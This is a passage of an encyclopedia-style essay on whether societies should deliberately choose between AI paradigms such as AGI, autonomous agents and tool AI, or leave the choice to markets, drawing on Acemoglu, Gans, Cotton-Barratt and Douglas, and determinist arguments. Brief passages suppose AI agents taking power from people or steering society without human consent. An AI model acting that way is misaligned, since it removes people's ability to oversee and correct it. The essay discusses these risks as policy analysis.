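# Choosing between AI paradigms: deliberate decision or market and institutional forces

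## AI paradigms and what it means to choose between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a text, diagnosing an illness or writing software. One system may only predict the shapes of protein molecules, while another holds conversations, writes programs and works through long projects on its own. An AI paradigm is a broad form of AI, defined by what its makers build it to do and how they build it. Economists, technologists and philosophers disagree about whether societies should deliberately decide which paradigms to allow, or whether competition, markets and existing institutions will determine this, and perhaps should.

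Much of the disagreement is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all the mental work that people do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it more narrowly and commercially as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, by the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026). Superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly every domain. Systems also differ in who decides and acts. An autonomous agent pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Tool AI informs or assists a person, who keeps the decision and takes the action. A program that suggests a route to a driver is tool AI, while a driverless taxi is an autonomous agent, though a narrow one.

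### Form, use and pace

A society can influence which form of AI developers build, how AI may be used, or how fast it is developed. A decision about one of these leaves the others largely open. In November 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, with different permitted uses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A pause changes only the timing, so the same AGI might arrive five years later.

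Public debate tends to mix questions about AI's form with questions about its pace. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts, and held 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found recurring debates over method (rules that experts write or abilities that emerge from masses of data), mind (whether AI is a tool or something like a coworker) and morality (above all, whether to slow AI down or speed it up). The debates over method and mind are about form, while the one over morality is mostly about pace.

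The distinction matters because objections to one kind of control may not apply to another. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), the economist Joshua Gans criticises a proposal by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu to keep AI systems inside safe domains. Gans calls this "walls on use" and fears that it would stop ordinary users and start-ups from experimenting. This is a serious objection to limits on use, but a much weaker one to a grant for building tool AI, which leaves everyone free to experiment. However, the form of an AI system can partly replace a rule about its use. A model that only predicts protein structures cannot break into a bank's computers, whoever owns it, while a general model may be able to unless its safeguards hold.

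### Acemoglu's four choices

Acemoglu wrote the best-known list of what is open to choice in AI. In his essay *AI’s biggest secret* (Prospect, June 2025), he complained that talk about AI treats its future as inevitable and leaves out the word "choice", and then named four choices.

*AGI or tools.* Developers can try to build machines that match people in almost every way, which is OpenAI's stated goal, or machines that extend what people can do. Acemoglu's examples of the second kind are the computer mouse and the hyperlink, which came from ideas about how machines could complement people, not from theories of general intelligence. He adds that pursuing AGI can do harm even if it fails, because developers neglect the tools they could have built instead.

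*Automation or new human capabilities.* Acemoglu and colleagues compare two imaginary software tools for aircraft mechanics. The "Automator" uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to tell the wearer what to do, so an airline can replace certified mechanics with people who can handle basic tools and follow directions. The "Assistant" takes diagnostic data, photographs and notes from a trained mechanic, recommends tests and repairs, and fills in the paperwork. Mechanics still use their training and can apply it to rarer faults. The Automator therefore makes a mechanic's knowledge less valuable, while the Assistant makes it more valuable. The Assistant comes close to what the three economists call pro-worker AI, which makes human skill more useful instead of less necessary, although they concede that it would also let novices compete with veterans. Among real products, driverless taxis replace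 the driver, while Schneider Electric's Electrician's Assistant suggests repairs from pictures of the equipment and drafts maintenance reports, reportedly in half the time that engineers needed before.

One choice is between general and domain-specific models. GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, can write a sonnet or an advertisement, whereas AlphaFold is specialised for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Acemoglu favours specialised models because he thinks it is hard to get deep expertise from a general one.

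The United States and China can race each other on AI, or they can share information and adopt common approaches to regulation. Acemoglu gives cancer and pandemics as examples of problems on which both would gain from working together.

Acemoglu argues that these choices reinforce one another. AGI requires large general models, because nobody could build human-like intelligence across all domains from models that each cover only one. A developer who expects machines to reach human ability will naturally want them to take over human tasks, so AGI and general models both encourage automation. If AGI is near, each government has reason to think that the first country to reach it will gain a great strategic advantage, which leaves little room for cooperation. The alternatives also reinforce one another, since specialised models that embody the knowledge of experienced workers are well suited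 to helping such workers.

This is a persuasive description of how the industry thinks, but it is weaker as a claim about which features must go together. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose achieving very broad ability through specialised models alone. Each would be a small language model trained on carefully selected data from one field and an explicit map of how the field's concepts relate. A small general model would split up each query and pass the parts on, so a question about a new drug might go to one specialist in biochemistry and another in law. With enough specialists, they expect such a "society" to approach the breadth of AGI. No working system exists yet on that scale, but if the design succeeded, a country could choose domain-specific models and still end up with something close to AGI.

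An AI system's architecture also does not determine whether it replaces workers or helps them, as products already on the market show. A driverless taxi is a specialised system that replaces a worker, while the Electrician's Assistant runs on a large language model and helps one. Incentives and expectations tend to make these features occur together, but a government that subsidised specialised models could not count on getting the rest of Acemoglu's programme.

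### From Licklider to the models of 2026

Acemoglu traces his preferred direction to J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist whose ideas helped lead to the internet. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider hoped for a partnership of people and computers that would think as no human brain had done. The proposal rested partly on a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. A computer could take over that work, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results.

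Licklider distinguished this from a kind of system already common in 1960, which engineers had meant to be fully automatic. Its human operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". Acemoglu's imaginary Automator, with the mechanic as its eyes and hands, would be such a system.

Others wanted the machine to do the thinking. The mathematician Alan Turing was discussing computers with human-level ability by 1949, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, tried to build them in the 1960s. In 1970 a magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and one at genius level a few months later.

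The contrast is less sharp than Prospect's readers would gather. Licklider wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He claimed that there would be a long interim before then in which people and computers together would make the main advances. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about fifteen years to use the partnership, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". His disagreement with Turing and Minsky was about what to build next. He gave no argument for keeping people in charge once machines could manage without them, so anyone who wants that needs to argue for it on other grounds.

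In December 2026 the leading paradigm is the large general model, which increasingly works as an autonomous agent. Belova and colleagues, who oppose the pursuit of AGI by scaling up such models, called it the dominant paradigm in March, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that AGI is central to the charters of several leading companies. These models can now do a wide range of work. Anthropic reports that the single model behind Fable and Mythos helped engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, produced original designs for three electronic devices that worked, settled two unsolved questions about black holes and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Acemoglu's 2025 remark that general models had few useful applications beyond coding now looks wrong. Specialised systems are still in use, but they do not set the industry's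 direction.

### Deliberate choice and undirected process

No parliament voted for the leading AI paradigm. A deliberate choice, as used here, means that a body acting for a society decides which AI paradigms to admit, favour or refuse, knowing the alternatives. In an undirected process, firms, buyers, researchers and states make many separate decisions, which together produce an outcome that none of them chose as a whole. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes technology's effects on jobs in this way, as the result of millions of decisions by businesses and entrepreneurs.

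Agriculture shows how far such a process can go. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* attributes its spread to competition between societies. Farming produced more food from a given piece of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger. When growing populations brought the two into conflict over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Hardly anyone would have chosen this result, and with Stone Age technology nobody could have refused it on behalf of humanity.

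Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. Not every undirected process leads to one, since buyers and sellers may well stumble on something that most people like. The term is neutral about value, so an evolutionary future might turn out to be a good one. Assadi counts a compromise that fully satisfies nobody as chosen, provided that the dominant parties could have agreed on it beforehand.

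A harder case is a society that deliberately sets up a market and accepts whatever comes out of it. For Assadi, the answer depends on where the competition came from. Societies set up contests on purpose when they have businesses compete for customers and politicians for votes, and the outcomes still count as chosen. If a legislature hears the arguments for AGI and for tool AI, concludes that buyers will judge better than it can, and leaves both legal, it has made a deliberate choice, even if AGI wins and most of the legislators had hoped it would not. If the legislature never takes up the matter, and AGI develops under contract and patent law that earlier legislators wrote for other purposes, then nobody acting for the society chose among the paradigms, even though the products on sale could be exactly the same.

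This example does not extend to rivalry between states, which nobody set up and nobody can repeal the way a legislature can repeal its own market rules. A country that opens its AI market only because its rivals have opened theirs is more like the hunter-gatherer who takes up farming than like the legislature in the example.

A defender of markets therefore does not have to oppose deliberate choice. The disagreement is often about whether a society should decide on a particular paradigm or only on the rules under which paradigms compete.

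### Can, should and who

Debates about AI paradigms involve at least three questions: whether societies can choose between them, whether they should, and who should do the choosing. The most common reply to proposals for steering AI, that it will happen anyway, addresses only the first. If the reply is correct, steering is futile, but the outcome is no better for being unavoidable. The merits of steering still have to be argued if the reply is wrong.

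One of the professionals whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed expected that people would "keep pushing for the scale, whether that's good or bad", and said that it was not for him to judge. Many others in the study also thought further scaling was inevitable. The interviews are good evidence of what people in the field believed in 2021 and 2023, but rather weak evidence that those beliefs were correct. The claim that "it will happen anyway" also needs to specify what "it" is. Even if larger general models are certain to come, how soon they will arrive, who may use them and for what purposes all remain open questions.

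People who think societies can choose between AI paradigms may still disagree about whether they should. Gans writes of the walls that Acemoglu wants around AI: "Can that be done? Probably. But is that what we want?" The AEI post argues similarly that a government could adopt a plan for pro-worker AI, but that technology almost never works as neatly as such plans suppose. Neither objection relies on inevitability, so evidence that past societies steered a technology would not by itself refute them.

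By default, the choice falls to developers. Gans points out that a person always chooses the objective that a machine-learning system pursues, so developers' preferences already reach everyone who uses the result. In the same exchange, Acemoglu maintains that democratic institutions should decide the direction of so important a technology. He lists the arguments for leaving it to experts instead: polarisation has weakened democratic decision-making, most citizens do not understand AI well enough, competition between laboratories and between the United States and China will keep development on a beneficial course, and today's AI leaders are broadly trustworthy. He doubts much of this. The argument from competition also differs from the rest, which are reasons to prefer one decision-maker to another. If competition did keep development on a beneficial course, that would be a reason to think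 that no one has to decide.

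## Deliberate choice: the argument that societies must decide

Many economists and AI researchers do not trust competition to keep AI on a beneficial course. Their case for a deliberate choice is spread over many essays and papers, most of which leave part of it unsaid. In full, it needs five premises:

1. More than one AI paradigm is feasible.
2. Paradigms differ in their effects on power, work and human control, in ways that later rules cannot fully correct.
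3. Undirected processes do not reliably pick the better paradigm.
4. Some body can decide for a society and make the decision hold.
5. Its decision would be legitimate, and no worse than what the undirected process would have produced.

If all five premises are true, a society that doesn't choose deliberately runs a risk it could have avoided. Each premise is fairly modest, since none requires showing that AGI would be a disaster or that markets usually fail. But the argument needs all five to be true. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together only about a 33 percent chance.

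Some critics think societies cannot choose between AI paradigms, either because other paradigms are not feasible or because no decision could hold. Others trust the undirected process, or distrust the body that would decide, and so think societies should not choose. *Technological determinism* and *Tool AI and other alternatives* address premise 1, and *Market failure and lock-in* addresses premise 3. *Competitive pressure* and *Technological restraint* address premise 4, and *Dispersed knowledge* and *Legitimate authority* address premise 5.

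Premise 2 comes first, because without it there is no hurry. A society could wait to see what AI does and then regulate it.

### The agent and the adviser

In *Two Models for Agentic AI*, Acemoglu (2025) uses bargaining to show how an AI adviser, a form of tool AI, might differ from an autonomous agent. He imagines one company selling an input to another. Suppose the input costs the seller $60 to make and is worth $100 to the buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the price determines how they split the $40 gain. Norms of fairness, contracts and the seller's other potential customers usually settle the split. If the seller had no other customers, a buyer who refused to pay more than $61 could take nearly all of the gain. Few people bargain like this, partly because a bad reputation would hurt them and partly because most lack the nerve or don't want to.

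A company could train an AI agent to bargain this way every time, and the seller could not persuade it to compromise. An adviser might recommend the same tactic, but a person would still decide whether to use it. Acemoglu expects more inequality at first, while only some companies and individuals have such agents. He thinks it would be no better if everyone had one. If the buyer's agent never goes above $61 and the seller's never goes below $99, there is no sale and both sides forgo the $40. He compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so an AI that has learned to win never swerves.

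The harm in this example requires an agent that holds out whatever happens and no person who can step in. Only the second condition is part of what makes the agent autonomous. The agent's refusal to yield comes from its training, and a company that wanted lasting suppliers might train its agent to offer fair terms quickly. *The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) predicts that AI negotiators will help people agree. AI proxies would conduct far more negotiations than people have time for, then bring the agreements back for approval. Two parties could even create agents for a single negotiation, let them share confidential information, and delete them afterwards so that nothing leaked. Neither prediction rests on an experiment. Acemoglu's example shows that the paradigm affects whether anyone can back down at the last moment, but not how often talks would fail.

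An adviser is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. A company can order its purchasing staff to do whatever the software recommends, which effectively makes the adviser an agent. Even people who are free to ignore advice may lose the ability to judge it. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about chatbots, most of which only advise. A search engine returns a list of sources to compare, and a spreadsheet shows its assumptions in its formulas, but a chatbot usually gives one finished answer. The paper cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, who asked models of different sizes and families for a metaphor about time and kept getting one of the same two answers. Ghosh and colleagues argue that people who rely on such answers may gradually lose the skill and motivation to frame problems and weigh evidence for themselves. This long-term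 loss is still a forecast, but if it is correct, a society that wants people to stay in control has to care about how an adviser presents its advice, as well as who makes the final decision.

### Rules on use

A government that feared uncompromising agents could, instead of banning them, require a named person to approve every contract above a certain value and make that person's company liable for the result. Belova and colleagues want a different form of AI altogether, but they still ask for a similar rule, under which the AI only recommends in high-stakes decisions, while a human decides and carries the moral liability. Such a rule makes an autonomous agent roughly an adviser. The same general model can be an agent or an adviser, depending on the software around it and the permissions its owner gives it, so choosing the form of AI and regulating its use are almost the same here.

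Rules on use and choices of form differ in how easy they are to enforce. An inspector can check that somebody approved a contract, but not whether that person thought about it, and in a firm that makes thousands of small deals an hour, people soon click "approve" without thinking. A program that forecasts prices and cannot send an offer needs no such inspector. However, this advantage lasts only as long as the missing ability is hard to add. Turning a predictor of protein structures into a negotiator would be hard, but a programmer would probably need only an afternoon to enable a general language model to send offers. A choice of form therefore offers little more than a rule on use unless it covers the underlying model as well as the product built on it.

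Rules on use also tend to arrive late. Ghosh and colleagues describe how easy conversational interfaces let people without technical skill produce sexual images of real women in minutes. Britain's Online Safety Act has needed several amendments to deal with new techniques for making such images, and these did not help the women who had already been victimized. But the problem in this example is delay, which a legislature could shorten without choosing between paradigms.

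Acemoglu himself gives an example in which the use of a technology mattered more than its form. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), he tells the economist Tyler Cowen that Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers created many new tasks for workers by redesigning jobs when they brought in robots, while American carmakers did not. If similar machines can have such different effects on work, managers, unions and labour law can correct a good deal after the technology arrives.

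### What later rules may fail to correct

The usual remedy for lost wages is redistribution, which leaves the direction of AI development alone and taxes the winners to compensate the losers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find that this can always make everyone better off if markets are perfect and redistribution costs little enough. If it costs too much, compensating the losers may be impossible. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask when it is better to steer technology towards innovations that raise the demand for labour. In their model, steering is more valuable when a country's safety nets are less efficient. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefit of steering grows at first, but past a critical threshold it shrinks and the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

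The economic case for choosing a paradigm early is strongest in a middle range, where AI threatens many jobs but human work is still worth a lot. If machines eventually do nearly everything better and more cheaply, building AI around human workers becomes a roundabout way of paying people. Korinek still rejects "technological fatalism" in *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, and says that society can and should steer AI.

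In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) make a more political objection to waiting. They support progressive taxes and a strong safety net, but they do not believe promises of future redistribution while the companies building AI do little to share power now. They add that transfers can backfire where a few firms dominate a market, because those firms raise their prices.

A broader worry is that the technology may change who is able to make the rules. The philosopher Langdon Winner asked in a 1980 essay whether artefacts have politics. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, complain that philosophers of technology have since focused too much on single devices and their immediate social effects. In their view, technologies also help to set the conditions that make politics possible. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe how AI could change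 those conditions. Elites share power partly because they need workers' cooperation to create wealth. Mass automation would weaken that need, and with it one of the economic supports of democracy. If a parliament planned to tax AI's owners later, its voters might by then have less bargaining power.

Cowen doubts that AI will centralise power much. He points out that many large American corporations already use open models, often Chinese ones that are not far behind the best proprietary systems, and he expects the gains to go to users, as they did with electricity and antibiotics. Acemoglu gives a roughly 30 percent chance that the makers of the large models will not capture the gains, though he admits he is making the number up. Cowen's argument is a good reply to the fear of a monopoly on AI, but a weaker reply to the fear that workers will lose leverage, because cheap models in every company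 would make it easier to do without workers, whoever built the models.

Loss of human control would be even harder to correct. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas consider the possibility that AI agents might take power from people altogether, in which case nobody could enforce a later rule. People disagree about how likely this is, but a society that thinks it possible has a reason to decide early about autonomous agents, and that reason does not apply to wages.

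Premise 2 is therefore stronger for some effects than for others. Later rules can do a lot about prices, contracts and incomes as long as governments can tax and enforce the law. Such rules are least dependable where the paradigm might weaken governments or the people who elect them.

### Objecting to the goal

Siddarth and colleagues criticize what they call "actually existing AI", meaning the AI that companies were building and funding in 2021 and the goals that guided them. They find three commitments in it: developers measure success by whether machines surpass people, they prize machines that work without human input or oversight, and, as a practical result, money and decisions end up with a small group of engineers. As an example, they cite the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in one year, through OpenAI, in the language model GPT-3, which a staff of about 150 developed. They estimate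 that this is roughly as much capital per employee as the Soviet state planning agency directed in 1975.

Siddarth and colleagues accuse AI laboratories of central planning, a charge that defenders of markets usually make against governments. They value work on ethics, safety and transparency, but do not believe it can fix the basic problem, any more than a more diverse aristocracy would have fixed the injustice of pre-revolutionary France. They suspect that such work may even do harm by making the enterprise look respectable.

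Siddarth and colleagues use social media to answer the objection that the profit motive is to blame and that companies could use the same techniques for better ends. Platforms train their algorithms to maximise clicks and engagement, which are poor measures even of long-run profit. Siddarth and colleagues therefore attribute the harm partly to the way AI turns every problem into a number to optimise. This is a fair point about incentives, but odd evidence against general autonomous systems. An algorithm that ranks posts is specialised, and a platform could change what it maximises without giving up on AGI.

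They refuse to name a single correct replacement, because that would repeat the centralisation they object to. They want researchers and funders to support many approaches that favour complementing people, broad participation, and decentralised projects that can build on one another. Their examples include Wikipedia and Taiwan's online platforms for public deliberation, which more than half of the country's 24 million citizens have used. They also praise AlphaFold, because it works on a problem where computers were already better than people and its results help medical scientists.

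The authors concede that they have no empirical measure of what these approaches achieve together. Their claim that the pursuit of general AI is unproductive is also less plausible now, given what general models can do in mathematics and engineering. Their worry about power does not depend on that claim. It may be more serious if the claim is wrong, because a few companies would then control something far more useful than the authors expected.

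Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, question the definition of the goal itself. They argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Anyone who defines it, in their view, has to judge which abilities are worth having. Definitions of AGI reflect different judgments. OpenAI's definition is based on economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether one could go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Another well-known framework excludes physical tasks without a stated reason.

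Such definitions can influence what developers build. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research on the standard levels of automation for cars, which engineers introduced to make communication clearer. Critics say the scale also promoted a single vision of transport, in which progress means more automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also question the common assumption that intelligence is only skill at reaching a given goal. Developers who accept this assumption will build machines that cannot evaluate whether the goal is worth pursuing. A society might prefer machines that could object to a goal, although many people who worry about control would find those more alarming.

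They conclude that the public should debate which kinds of machine intelligence are worth pursuing, and that the people AI affects should have a say. They suggest using elected representatives and citizens' assemblies rather than holding a referendum on every question. They also think it is not enough for experts to be open about their values. They note that developed countries supplied 89 percent of the government reviews of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary for policymakers, and that lay readers mostly lack the expertise to use the experts' openness to develop real alternatives.

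The claim that the public must decide needs more support than the fact that the choice involves values. What makes a good car also depends on values, yet most societies leave car design to makers and buyers, within safety rules. The case for a public decision is much stronger for AGI than for a repair assistant or a weather model, because advocates of AGI expect it to change nearly everyone's life, including the lives of people who never buy it. A system that can break into a bank is also dangerous however a citizens' assembly defines intelligence, because the definition does not change what the system can do.

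Acemoglu's version is now milder than his critics often suppose. When Cowen asked whether a regulator should inspect how companies use AI and approve only what helps workers, Acemoglu replied that he had never argued for that and did not believe in it. He wants to change what technology entrepreneurs aspire to first, with public policy in a supporting role. Under this approach, a society favours some paradigms without refusing the others. That requires less authority and knowledge than a ban, but it depends on companies changing their minds.

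### Is not choosing also a choice?

A legislature that never takes up the choice between AI paradigms has not chosen one. People who want societies to decide often say that societies will decide in any case, because not choosing is also a choice. This is false as a general claim, but it contains some truth, which is easier to see if we distinguish between causing an outcome, allowing it, and being answerable for it.

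Suppose an airline buys Acemoglu's Automator and replaces its certified mechanics with cheaper staff. The airline and the software's maker cause the change. The legislature allows the change if it could have prevented it, for instance by requiring certified mechanics, but did not. The legislature is answerable to the mechanics, meaning it owes them an account of what happened, if it had the power to act and a duty to oversee such matters. This is true even if it never debated the issue, and its failure to consider the issue may be part of what it has to explain.

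Cotton-Barratt and Douglas give factory farming as an example of an outcome that no one chose as a whole. Many people like to eat meat, and markets turned their separate preferences into farms that many find repugnant. Most shoppers never voted for these farms, but governments could have regulated them differently, so governments are responsible for the result in a way that a single shopper is not.

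Governments also usually play a part in automation. Siddarth and colleagues point to taxes and regulations that make machinery artificially cheap compared with labour. A state with such a tax code has helped cause automation that it may attribute to the market, but it still has not chosen an AI paradigm.

A government can therefore be answerable for an outcome it did not choose, so leaving AI to the market needs a justification just as steering it does. That justification may be sound, because officials may have good reasons to think they would choose worse. But a government cannot be answerable for outcomes it had no power to prevent. A small country that cannot affect how the large laboratories build AI neither chose nor allowed their paradigm, though it may still have to account for how its own hospitals use the resulting systems.

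### The Choice Transition

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas place the question in a longer history. They would explain the world of ten billion years ago through physics, the world of ten million years ago through biological evolution, and the world of ten thousand years ago through culture and the spread of ideas. Each of these forces, which they call blind, produced the next without foresight. Evolution did not give rise to human culture in order to get life into space, and early people made cheese long before anyone knew about bacteria.

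People can look ahead, and have steered on a fairly large scale when they eradicated smallpox or founded the United Nations. But they have trouble steering the world's long-run course because they understand it poorly, many of them care more about the near future, and they find it hard to coordinate. Laws and institutions that earlier generations chose, and that are now hard to change, therefore shape much of that course. Market forces and arms races also shape much of it, though nobody chose them, and they could lead to what Assadi calls an evolutionary future.

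In the essay, deliberate steering means acting on large-scale preferences with enough foresight to anticipate how future forces will interact. The Choice Transition is the process by which such steering becomes and stays strong enough to decide which new forces gain influence. It could happen if some actor or coalition had enough power, understood how new forces arise, cared about the long term and could coordinate to carry out its plans. A well-informed liberal democracy might qualify, so this need not involve a dictator or a world government. Many groups with different aims might also qualify if they could foresee a harmful dynamic and agree to avoid it.

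Deliberate steering might become permanent, according to one argument, because the people doing it can anticipate what might replace it. Evolution could neither foresee nor prevent culture overtaking it as the leading force. People who steer deliberately can see possible successors coming, block those they do not want, and watch for new ones that arise from within. If they keep their foresight, their power and their wish to stay in charge, only something beyond their reach, such as an alien invasion, could displace them.

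Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think such a transition is very likely at some point, and that AI may bring it sooner. AI could improve foresight and coordination, and could concentrate power by replacing workers. AI agents might do the steering themselves, with or without human consent. Automated research might make all of this happen quickly. But AI could also strengthen the blind forces. Companies can now pursue some values besides efficiency, partly because the people running competing companies have consciences too, and because those companies cannot easily expand to replace them. AI-run competitors might have neither limit.

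The essay's "very likely" is a best guess, not based on a model. One reader replied that the essay understates the difficulty. Most of the earlier forces were forms of competition, the reader argued, so permanent steering would mean controlling all competition forever, including any within the steerers' own thinking. Learning itself may depend on trying variations and keeping what works, which would bring back blind selection wherever a civilisation still wanted to improve. The essay accepts that foresight might never catch up with a more complex world. Permanent steering is therefore best treated as possible if the essay's conditions hold, and it is far from clear that any real society could keep meeting them.

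A decision about AI paradigms would be much smaller than this, since a country could refuse autonomous agents in one decade and admit them in the next. But the two are connected, because the kind of AI people build affects who will later be able to steer. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas favour building AI that improves people's understanding and helps them cooperate, in the hope that a broad coalition could bring about the transition before any single actor seized control. Permanence would make a good choice more valuable and a bad one much worse, which is why some people fear that the choosers would bind every later generation. A society with that fear might try to prevent the transition, but Cotton-Barratt and Douglas point out that this would take deliberate steering too.

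## Technological determinism: whether invention follows a fixed course

The argument for deliberate choice begins with the premise that more than one AI paradigm is feasible. Technological determinists think societies have much less choice than this suggests, because human decisions do little to change the course of technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes the strong form of this view as the claims that technology follows a logic of its own and that this logic dictates how society changes. The first claim is the one that threatens the premise. If it is true, physics and economics have already settled whether AGI or tool AI will be developed, and a parliament's decision between them cannot change the outcome.

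In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply technological determinism to AI and call the choice between autonomous agents and tools that assist people a false one. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to work there. They therefore have a commercial interest in persuading readers, though their argument could still be correct.

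### The argument and its four claims

The argument has six steps:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could invent the telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Nobody designed this "tech tree" of dependencies either.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, someone soon makes the invention, and often several people make it independently.
3. Societies that have never met develop the same basic technologies, which suggests that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
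4. Humanity will therefore develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides.
5. In particular, no society can permanently give up a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
6. AI that does whole jobs offers such advantages. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

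Barnett and his co-authors conclude that autonomous agents will replace human labour, and that people can only choose whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. They also argue that full automation would be good because it would bring abundance and medical cures.

Calling a technology "inevitable" can mean four things: that it will appear at all, that it will appear at a certain time, that it will take a certain form, or that people will adopt it widely. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Someone was probably bound to invent the light bulb, but it doesn't follow that it had to arrive in 1879, contain a carbonised filament or replace gas lamps in every city.

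A determinist who argues that societies cannot choose between AI paradigms mainly needs to show that the adoption of AGI is inevitable. Even if some laboratory were certain to build AGI, tool AI would still be feasible, and each country would still have to decide which of the two to allow in its hospitals, courts and factories. The choice disappears only if AGI spreads so widely that a country can no longer manage with tool AI alone. The exception is a society that wants no AGI anywhere because it fears that one uncontrolled system could endanger everyone. That society's plan fails if anyone builds AGI, so the determinist needs to show only that its invention is inevitable.

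### Whether a technology appears at all

The most secure step in the argument for determinism is the first, that inventions build on earlier ones. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, writing in Asterisk, describes his chart of more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, with over 1,700 connections between them. Everything after the first hand axe descends from something earlier. But many of the connections record who inspired whom rather than strict prerequisites. One line runs from the Colt revolver, through an astronomer's revolving camera for photographing Venus as it crossed the sun, to Edison's movie camera. Someone could presumably have invented the movie camera without the revolver. The chart also contains only the branches that people actually followed, so it can show that technologies do not appear before their prerequisites, but not that they must appear once those prerequisites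 exist.

Barnett and his co-authors support that second point with examples of simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. The world would still have had cheap aluminium if Hall had died young. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an invention still in progress, for a nearly identical design.

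Kelly (2010) made a similar argument from a larger collection of 1,546 cases that the psychologist Dean Simonton had assembled. But even a long list of such cases does not show how common they are. So Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that start from a whole population of ideas and count how many had more than one discoverer. The main ones are by Hagstrom (1974), Hill and Stein (2020), Painter and colleagues (2020), Bikard (2020), and Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020).

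| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Survey of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966 | 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to their current result, which implies about 2.5 percent over a whole project |
| Hill and Stein | Records of the protein structures that biologists solved, 1999–2017 | More than one team independently solved 2.9 percent of proteins |
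| Painter and colleagues | New technical words in articles on evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | More than one paper introduced the same word in the same year in 197 of 3,488 cases (5.6 percent) |
| Bikard | Pairs of biomedical papers that later authors habitually cite together | 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million papers |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | US patent office decisions on rival claims to one invention, 1998–2014 | 1,329 decisions, or about 0.02 percent of successful applications |

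The protein study is the most convincing of these. Biologists normally deposit a finished structure in a shared database before they publish, and the deposit usually stays confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see nearly every structure anyone solved, including those from teams that came second. Clancy thinks the evolutionary medicine figure is too high, because a single author can introduce a word in several papers, and considers 2 to 3 percent plausible for science. Bikard's method misses many cases because it finds only papers that others have cited often enough.

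Clancy then asks what would happen if the first discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 54 to 67 percent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). By this estimate, a typical discovery has a less than even chance of being published by someone else within two decades. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, and nobody knows whether it does.

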